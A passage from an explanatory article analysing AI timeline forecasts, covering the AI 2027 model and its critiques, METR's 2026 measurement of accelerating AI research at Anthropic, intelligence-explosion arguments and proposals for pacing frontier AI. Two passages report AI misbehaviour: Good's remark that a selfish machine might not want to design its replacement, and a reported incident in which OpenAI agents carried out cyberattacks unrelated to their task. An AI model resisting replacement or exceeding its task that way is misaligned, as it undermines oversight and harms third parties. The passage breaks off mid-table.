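The table shows the formula's results for both thresholds and for an absurdly low starting point. The calculations leave out the speed-up from AI and assume 167 working hours per month.

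| Starting horizon | Threshold | Time needed, exponential growth | Time needed, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Six weeks | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | Ten years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | Six weeks | 206 months | 45 months |

An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds could do nothing at all, yet on the faster curve it would become a superhuman coder in under four years. When a Reddit user ran the real program with this starting value, the most likely date stayed in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the runs that used other curves took much longer. The state of AI in 2025 therefore affected the forecast as a whole, but it had little effect on the runs that produced the earliest dates.

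titotal grants that a curve with an impossible end can still be a fair approximation for a few years. In that case, the forecasters need some reason to choose it over other accelerating curves, and titotal found theirs weak. They thought that moving from week-long to year-long tasks would take fewer new skills than moving from an hour to a week. titotal doubts this for AI, which learns from examples, since far fewer examples of year-long projects exist. They also pointed out that companies now released models sooner after training them. But if older models waited longer for release, the real intervals between them were longer than their release dates suggest, and progress was slower than it looked. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

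Their other evidence was METR's finding that horizons had recently begun to double faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests this kind of claim by fitting several curves to past results and checking how well each predicts results left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, including METR's horizons. Across those three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, the second steeper than the first. Epoch AI plotted horizons on a logarithmic scale, so for them this means one exponential trend gave way to a faster one. The forecasters were right that progress had accelerated, but a single change of trend is poor support for doubling times that keep shrinking.

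### How well the model fitted the past

Very different curves can fit METR's data equally well because there are only 11 measurements. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable quantities, that were nearly identical over the past. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months for that year.

The model's formula for how much AI speeds up AI progress fitted the past badly. One of the forecasters guessed that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster between 2022 and 2024, so the model set the present speed-up at about 1.1. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it implied that progress was now about two-thirds faster than in 2022. For the formula to fit both the past and the present, the speed-up when a superhuman coder arrives would have to be only 1.17, which would remove most of the acceleration the scenario depends on.

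The program also differed from its write-up. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, with an assumed ceiling. When titotal fitted the curve without assuming a ceiling, the fit put AI close to its maximum score already. But the program used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand instead of the fit. Lifland replied that the fit had informed those dates. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the word after finding the dates in one of the write-up's tables.

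A graph on the scenario's website caused more confusion. The model had not generated the curve, and the caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, whereas the model used 10%. Kokotajlo and Alexander nevertheless presented a new AI result as consistent with the graph's prediction. Lifland later plotted actual runs of the model beside the curve and agreed that the curve did not represent them.

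### The authors' reply

Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, promised to correct several errors and paid a $500 bounty for them. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". They first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median much, then edited this to say that it plausibly would. Lifland had already prepared a revised model, which treated the rate at which doubling times shrink as uncertain and moved his median to 2030. It also made shrinking doubling times more likely, with about a 90% chance that they would begin eventually, and titotal saw no better justification for this than before.

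The AI 2027 team also asked which model people should use instead. titotal declined to offer one and advised making plans that would still work if the predicted date were badly wrong. That is good advice where such plans exist, but someone who has to plan for either an early or a late date still needs a rough probability for each.

The authors' claim was modest. titotal drew six curves, endorsing none, to show how little the data constrained the forecast. Three of the curves reached the six-week threshold for a superhuman coder by mid-2027, one reached it in 2029, METR's own trend reached it in 2031, and one never did.

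Later measurements fit the model better than the critique might suggest. METR's 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes in early 2025 to 3.1 hours in May 2026. Over those roughly fifteen months, the model's exponential curve would have reached 2.5 hours and its faster curve 3.6, both without any speed-up from AI. Both are closer to the measured figure than the long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, which would have given about 1.1 hours. The comparison is rough, since METR changed its set of tasks in between, and fifteen months is too short to tell the model's two curves apart.

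### Five years later

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides future AI progress into three stages. In the first, AI improves until an "automated coder" can replace a company's entire programming staff. In the second, it acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher and counts as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the third, it improves itself until it reaches the limits of intelligence or runs short of compute.

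With Lifland's central values and the faster growth curve, the old model's forecast for a superhuman coder was January 2027. The new model's forecast was December 2031. The authors give an approximate breakdown of the difference.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
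| Counting experimental compute as well as labour | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from seeing 80% horizons grow more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from correcting or reconsidering the model. The authors had unknowingly assumed that improvements in software would not get harder to find. They had also made a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. titotal had attacked the same part of the model, but for failing to match the past.

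The third stage depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the April 2025 model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which produced runaway progress. In the new model's central case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves, though doublings still get shorter in 38% of Lifland's runs. The new model can therefore produce either runaway progress or a slowdown, depending largely on the estimate of how fast AI's taste improves.

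The growth curve also still mattered a lot. Kokotajlo's settings gave a date of 2029 for an automated coder. When he changed only the growth curve, to a plain exponential, the date became 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, it was 2030. He wrote that he was "quite nervous" about relying so much on METR's trend.

### Replacing the time horizon

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their dates forward again, partly because horizons were doubling faster and partly because they had lowered their estimate of the ability needed to automate coding. By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred a different measure, uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate (uplift − 1), the part AI adds.

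Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and estimated that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. That amount must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, roughly what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date is November 2027. If the doubling time stays at five months but present uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered about the lowest possible value, the date is April 2030.

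This simple model avoids the worst fault of the old curve, because a lower starting value now makes a real difference to the date. The threshold also matters less than it did, since raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's central value, adds less than four months. The main weakness is now the measurement of uplift, for which the team had to rely heavily on programmers' self-reports.

They also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date "independently", and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because he chose the doubling times and thresholds for all three methods himself. The group also admits that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Lifland had looked at the simplified uplift model's results before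 he chose his uplift settings.

The people who built the model disagree on the date. A reader pointed out that Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians for TED-AI were no closer together than before, although the event was supposed to be getting near. Lifland called this "somewhat concerning". The two use the same equations and much the same evidence, so they differ mostly because they make different estimates of quantities that nobody has measured well.

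In August the group also clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Until then the authors had not settled this, and some had been assuming the opposite of what their documentation implied. A small shift between an earlier forecast and a later one may therefore reflect a different assumption rather than a change of mind about AI.

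### November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic then surprised the group. METR had measured the company's pace by a combined score for its models, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of 0.9 is 0.72). Lifland and colleagues report that even in the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

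They responded with several simple extrapolations.

| What they extrapolated | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, in a straight line at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift as reported by staff, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra research speed gained with each point of ability | July or December 2027 |
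| Tom Davidson's small model of AI improving itself | During 2027 |

The extrapolations of taste, reported uplift and task automation leave out any further acceleration from AI, so their dates could be too late. Staff may overestimate their own uplift, which would make the date based on their reports too early. Davidson's model applies only if AI can keep speeding up its own improvement without more chips. Most of the table's five rows use figures from the same company or from METR's report about it, so they are not fully independent.

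The group also ran its full model with many combinations of values and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of those runs reached a SAR by February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because the runs that met both conditions were accelerating less steeply.

Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from a surprise if at least one of the model's runs has the right explanation. If none does, the filter keeps runs that match the new number for the wrong reasons. In the median surviving run, for example, AI already had the research taste of the company's median researcher in September 2026. This estimate was inferred from the speed-up, not measured directly. It may still be right. In August the group cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation organisation, in which Claude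 Opus 5 equalled expert humans on research tasks with checkable answers.

A surprise of this size should also reduce trust in the model. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the model's structure, and gave a reported speed-up of 1.7 a 4% chance if the structure was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong or METR's measurement was off. After reading such a report, her confidence in the structure should fall to 44% (0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, against 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). These numbers are invented, but they show why she shouldn't simply adopt the filtered date. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but could not reach strong conclusions.

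The 1.7 is uncertain. The Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", 凤凰网, 2026) notes that METR's total ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of test questions. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the figure for the filter could be anywhere from 1.08 to 2.5. Tadepalli thinks extra experimental compute explains much of the speed-up, which would lower the figure further. A value near 1.1 would have given the group little reason to change its August dates.

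Its forecast of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends on a further step, from AI research to every other kind of expertise. The documentation for the December model described its conversion between the two as very rough. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly finds METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence.

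### Instability or updating?

In 2025, the model's date for a superhuman coder moved five years later. In 2026, its authors moved their expectations for AI research sharply earlier. Critics could call these revisions instability, while the authors could call them learning, and each description fits part of the record.

The move in 2025 was mainly a correction. The January 2027 date had rested largely on assumptions that the forecasters no longer accepted, and neither the many simulated runs nor the smooth graphs had revealed the problem. The model Lifland was using had given December 2028, but he had forecast 2030 because he expected the model to contain errors he couldn't yet see.

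The move in November 2026 was mainly a response to evidence, and a large jump is not irrational in itself. In December 2025 Lifland had given an automated coder about a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027. A SAR would require at least an automated coder, and by November 2026 he thought a SAR likely in 2027. If a forecaster with sound probabilities gives an event a 12% chance, the chance that she will ever raise it to 50% is at most 24%, because half of the events that reach 50% should happen. Jumps like Lifland's should therefore occur occasionally. A forecaster's method would be at fault if most of the events she considered improbable became probable and then failed to happen.

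Kokotajlo is more open to criticism for delaying a revision he expected to make. In December 2025 he moved his dates to a year later than the model's, but wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates. He also wrote that he expected his next revision, due within about three months, to shorten his timelines, and it did. A forecaster who can predict the direction of his next revision should make it immediately, so Kokotajlo should have adjusted his dates at once, even if the information was too confidential to explain.

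The group's estimates of how closely events were tracking its scenario also changed quickly. In August it estimated that AI progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, depending on the calculation, and its figure for how much AI sped up software research lagged well behind the other measures. In November it put that speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. The figure moved this far because METR had obtained access to internal data and the earlier figure had been partly a guess, not because AI had changed that much in three months.

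Mowshowitz observes that when progress feeds on itself, small changes in acceleration greatly change the date. A more detailed model is still sensitive to those changes, but readers can use it to see which number to argue about. At the end of 2026, that number is the share of Anthropic's speed-up that comes from AI. Half of the filtered runs contain a SAR by February 2027, so if none has appeared by that summer, most of the runs behind the shortest date will have been wrong.

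## What has to be true for superintelligence to arrive soon?

AI Futures Project's model quantifies an argument that is almost seventy years old. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". In 1965 he strengthened "clearly" to "unquestionably". He was too confident both times, because each of the argument's several premises is open to doubt.

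### From one better machine to an explosion

Good's ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at all intellectual work, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can. If people designed the first one, it could therefore design a machine better than itself. The second machine could do the same, and so on.

The first round follows from the definition, but the second needs the further assumption that a more intelligent machine is also a better designer of machines. The argument also implies no date, since it begins when an ultraintelligent machine already exists.

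The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing steps. In Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, the argument has three premises:

1. People will create AI at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries.
2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades.
3. If it does, superintelligence will follow within decades.

Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, a higher bar than most forecasters now set. He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Someone who has trained a human-level AI can improve the learning algorithm and train it for longer,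 whereas parents have no comparable way to improve on ordinary reproduction. The third premise is Good's argument.

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. A forecaster who wants to use his argument for 2027 has to replace "centuries" and "decades" with "years". Justifying that change requires measurements of actual AI systems, because general facts about brains and evolution aren't enough.

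He also listed what could prevent an explosion. He calls the last two items in the table "defeaters", meaning things that stop humans or machines from using an ability they have.

| What could go wrong | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|
| Human intelligence is already near the maximum | Unlikely, since evolution would have had to stop just short of it |
| People can't build anything more intelligent than themselves | Unlikely |
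| Each improvement leads to a smaller one | Perhaps the most serious of the first three |
| AI gets better at designing AI, but not at much else | An open question |
| War, an accident or a shortage of resources intervenes | Possible |
| People or machines choose not to go on, or someone prevents them | The likeliest defeater |

Good (1962) noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

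### Is there one thing called intelligence?

In his premises, Chalmers compares people and machines on a single scale. Kevin Kelly, who also proposed the Maes-Garreau law, thinks no such scale exists. Kelly (2017) lists five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI, says that no evidence supports any of them, and answers each with a claim of his own.

| Assumption | Kelly's answer |
|---|---|
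| AI is already becoming more intelligent at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| People will build a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Human minds are specialised, and artificial ones will be too |
| Silicon can reproduce human intelligence | Cost will limit how closely anyone can imitate it |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of it is finite |
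| Superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The best reply is that superintelligence could exist even if Kelly is right on all five points. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, makes this argument. A superintelligence only has to outperform people; it doesn't have to resemble a human mind or be unlimited. The post compares intelligence to playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills. Every major-league center fielder is far better at it than the post's author because they are all better at every one of those skills. But if intelligence is also made up of many skills, machines would probably overtake people gradually, one skill after another, and superintelligence might have no clear arrival date.

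Chalmers's argument also works without a single scale of intelligence. It requires only that one ability, such as programming, helps to create systems with more of that ability, and that other important abilities increase along with it.

Recent results have weakened several of Kelly's points. He found "zero evidence" of exponential improvement, but METR's time horizons have doubled repeatedly since 2019. He argued that a mind built to do everything can't match specialised ones, but in 2026 Claude, a general-purpose model, proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance. He also asked why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum, a possibility that is hard to maintain for mathematics after such a proof.

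Kelly's fifth point has held up better. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds progress back. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age by thinking alone, because biologists need experiments, which can go only as fast as the processes in living cells. Similarly, he argues that physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This is mainly an objection to forecasts of what superintelligence would do after it arrived. But Kelly adds that inventing better minds also takes experiments. In AI research these use computing power, so the objection applies to an intelligence explosion as well.

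### How fast can the gains shrink?

Good's second round and every later one depend on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example, the thesis would fail if a 10% improvement led to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The table shows where this and some milder cases would end if the first machine is 10% more intelligent than people and each machine designs the next.

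| Size of each gain | Highest level reached | Generations needed for 100 times human level |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | No limit | 49 |
| 2% smaller than the last (10%, 9.8%, 9.6% …) | About 130 times human level | 144 |
| 5% smaller than the last | About 7 times | Never |
| Half the last | About 1.2 times | Never |

Superintelligence is therefore still possible with diminishing returns, if they are mild enough. Its arrival date also depends on how long each generation takes. At one month each, 49 generations take about four years and 144 take twelve, so a small change in how quickly returns diminish could turn a near-term forecast into a distant one.

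The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the returns will diminish too much. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and attacks only the assumption that it will then grow explosively until it is orders of magnitude beyond us. He gives five reasons for doubt:

- An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
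- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps become instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, it runs only ten times as fast.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits, as they have for the shrinking of transistors.
- Performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction.

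He adds that rapid growth often stops. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population in 2026.

Thorstad also points out that Chalmers gives little evidence for proportionality. Chalmers's main example is Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but produced a computer, where the average person would have produced nothing important. Turing worked when the subject was new and the easiest discoveries were still available, so we can't infer from his success what would happen in the hundredth round of improvement. Some of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't design a computer. Chalmers concedes much of this in a second paper, also called *The Singularity*, which replies to 26 articles about the first. He writes that he has no knockdown argument and that his case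 may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, which none of the articles had focused on.

The strongest reply to Thorstad is that more researchers can make up for harder problems. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The research needed to sustain it rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the doublings continued because companies paid for that research. Once AI can do research, a company can add researchers by running as many copies as its chips allow. Thorstad answers that discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. That is true, but the outcome depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, which has to be measured.

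His argument also concerns a more distant target than most current forecasts do. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) or top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) may be that close. If a bottleneck limited AI research to ten times its present speed, a year's progress would still take only about five weeks. Chalmers argues that even if algorithms stopped improving, faster and more numerous AIs might come close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that accomplishes in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years.

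METR's work has weakened Thorstad's fifth reason more than his others. He asked his opponents to name a measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and said nobody had supplied a plausible one. Time horizons are now one, but only for software tasks, and a task that takes twice as long doesn't necessarily require twice the intelligence. Whether growth is exponential also depends on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, and a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Asking when AI will be able to do a particular job is more useful than asking whether its intelligence grows exponentially.

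### Five preconditions

Most near-term forecasts now rely on recursive self-improvement, the route Good described. The obstacles above correspond to five preconditions for this route, only some of which apply to the others.

| Precondition | Necessary on every route? |
|---|---|
| AI can do AI research | Yes by the time superintelligence arrives, but only recursive self-improvement needs it earlier |
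| The gains feed back strongly enough | No |
| Chips, power, money and data suffice | Yes, in differing amounts |
| Ability extends beyond tasks with checkable answers | Yes |
| Nobody stops the process | Yes |

AI research is a cognitive task, so a superintelligence could do it almost by definition. Anyone who thinks AI won't be able to do AI research by 2030 should therefore think superintelligence is unlikely by then, whatever the route. *you can ignore that ai 2027 forecast*, a blog post from 2025, disputes the AI 2027 scenario on this point. The post argues that AI could write code and summarise papers, but that nobody had given a good reason to expect it to match the best humans at judging results, spotting gaps or choosing between lines of research. Some of its evidence soon went out of date. It treats the absence of GPT-5 as a sign that OpenAI had nothing worth the name, but OpenAI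 released GPT-5 later that year. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributed faster progress since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. Amodei runs one of the companies concerned, but METR's November estimate broadly supports his claim. It is still reasonable to ask for evidence about AI's research judgement, and forecasters now have some.

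Only recursive self-improvement requires strong feedback. Human researchers could in principle reach superintelligence by scaling up present methods or finding a new one, using AI as an ordinary tool. Weak feedback would therefore count against the earliest dates more than against superintelligence itself.

All routes require chips, electricity and money. The need for data varies more, and a new method might manage with what exists.

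Superintelligence is broad by definition, so every route to it must produce breadth, though that might come last. Chalmers points out that a system that can design AI need not be good at anything else, as long as it can design systems that are. An AI with no talent for diplomacy might still work out how to train a good diplomat. But if the training required data from years of real negotiations, it would take years, however good the AI's ideas were.

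Stopping the process would also close every route to superintelligence, but a rule against one route might leave others open. If governments banned only automated AI research, for example, people could keep scaling up models themselves.

### A deliberate slowdown

Chalmers discussed government action with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the United States would not block advanced AI, because blocking it would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. The same worry affects the 2026 proposals, many of which come from the people building the systems.

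In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They want the option of a slowdown, and say the world lacks the means to carry one out. Each company and country is also under pressure not to slow down alone.

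In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define "pacing" as controlling when developers in one country or worldwide build AI above a set level of ability. They suggest that the United States could begin with its own companies. They argue that this would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less capable. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) uses "capability restraint" to mean the general ability to hold back AI when safety requires it, and treats it as one of three things that determine whether people can develop AI safely.

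Amodei's September essay contains a plan with three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic has committed itself to this.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some forms of agreement would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

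He says pacing does not mean halting training, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He thought the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about safety from models that weak. He was alarmed by the speed of progress and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task.

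Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reports that the heads of other large AI companies supported Amodei's call within days. China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In November, Mowshowitz recounts, Paul Christiano went further than Amodei and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Agreement among company leaders makes a slowdown more plausible than it was in 2023. But Anthropic can take only the first of Amodei's steps on its own, and that step would let outsiders verify a slowdown but would not cause one.

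Forecasters mostly assume there will be no deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 only if there is no substantial slowdown of this kind, but they also campaign for such a slowdown. These positions are consistent, just as a doctor can predict what will happen to a patient without treatment and then recommend treatment. An unconditional forecast would also need estimates of how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to assume no major disruption, whereas Lifland and colleagues' forecast has to allow for a war that destroyed chip factories, because that would not be a deliberate slowdown.

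The length of a slowdown matters more for early dates than for late ones. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 31% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 47% by 2030 and 76% by 2040, assuming no slowdown. If an agreement at the end of 2026 delayed everything by two years, her chances would fall to zero for 2028, 31% for 2030 and about 71% for 2040.

Amodei and the employees who signed the statement both gave rapid progress as a reason for acting, so a slowdown is most likely in the cases where superintelligence would otherwise come soonest. A forecaster who assumes a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI advances will give too much probability to the earliest dates.

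### Speed, scale and direction

Williams divides the near-term view into three claims: AI will automate most of the work of building AI within a few years, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. He doubts all three, but he accepts that AI is improving rapidly and doesn't think human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce. He calls this position "responsible AI scepticism".

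Williams, like Thorstad, starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. How much evidence is needed depends on the starting probability. A base rate like Davidson's gives roughly a 3% chance of superintelligence in the next ten years. Someone who moves from 3% to 60% needs evidence that is nearly fifty times as likely if superintelligence is coming in that period as if it isn't. Suppose she thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is five times as likely if it is coming. Three independent results that strong would be more than enough, but results from the same few models are not independent.

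The principle also depends on how someone describes the claim. Many near-term forecasters begin with the claim that AI will go on improving at its recent rate for two more years, which does not sound extraordinary. The dispute is about the steps that lead from there to the claim that the largest transformation in history will begin by 2028, which does sound extraordinary.

Williams accepts that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and thinks this should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He thinks the best of them show at most that self-improvement will be slower than enthusiasts expect, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and its effects more gradual. They don't show that AI is heading somewhere other than superintelligence. This fits Thorstad's argument about rates of growth and Kelly's point about experiments. Other sceptics concede less. In *Superintelligence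 is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport flatly denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligent AI.

People who agree about the direction of AI progress can still disagree widely about dates. Someone who accepts everything Williams concedes could expect superintelligence in 2028 or in 2080, depending on how much they think improvements in AI will speed up AI research.

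## Is AI research speeding itself up, and could it run away?

AI is already speeding up AI research at the leading companies. The best public estimate of how much comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, the report that led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. This speedup won't necessarily run away, because research can double its pace and then level off if each round of improvement adds less to the next.

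### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the evaluators saw the scores of unreleased models but never asked to try the models themselves.

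Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR plotted each model's score against the date when most Anthropic employees could first use the model, and compared the slopes before and after October 2025.

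| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the test questions are | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row is more troubling, because METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. When a model starts to solve the hardest questions, the size of its improvement depends on how much harder those questions are than the rest. On the public benchmark evidence alone, the speed-up could be close to zero.

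METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster. However, the unreleased models are hard to reconcile with a single jump at Claude Mythos, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit such a jump with no lasting change of pace.

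METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. This is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was mainly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life".

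Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible reason, and METR was free to say where a redaction mattered, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

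The case doesn't seem weaker in the unredacted version. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same document that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close the figure was to two.

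Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two. Its threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in a filing for investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

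### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in three steps.

The first step separates the contribution of algorithms from that of training compute. A model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose ability used to grow by 1 unit a year, with each supplying half. Training compute still grows at its old rate, so it still supplies 0.5 units a year. If total growth has doubled to 2 units, algorithms must now supply 1.5, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the growth, they need to improve only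 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step separates labour from experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use experimental compute. Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter equally, so that

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute).

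If experimental compute has stayed on its old trend, labour must rise by the square of the increase in pace, so a pace 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The third step accounts for discoveries getting harder. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be about 10. She calls the figure very uncertain but notes that it agrees well with the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

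Her method magnifies any error in its starting figure. The table repeats the first two steps for several speed-ups, assuming that algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier growth.

| Overall speed-up from AI | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed, before discoveries get harder |
|---|---|---|
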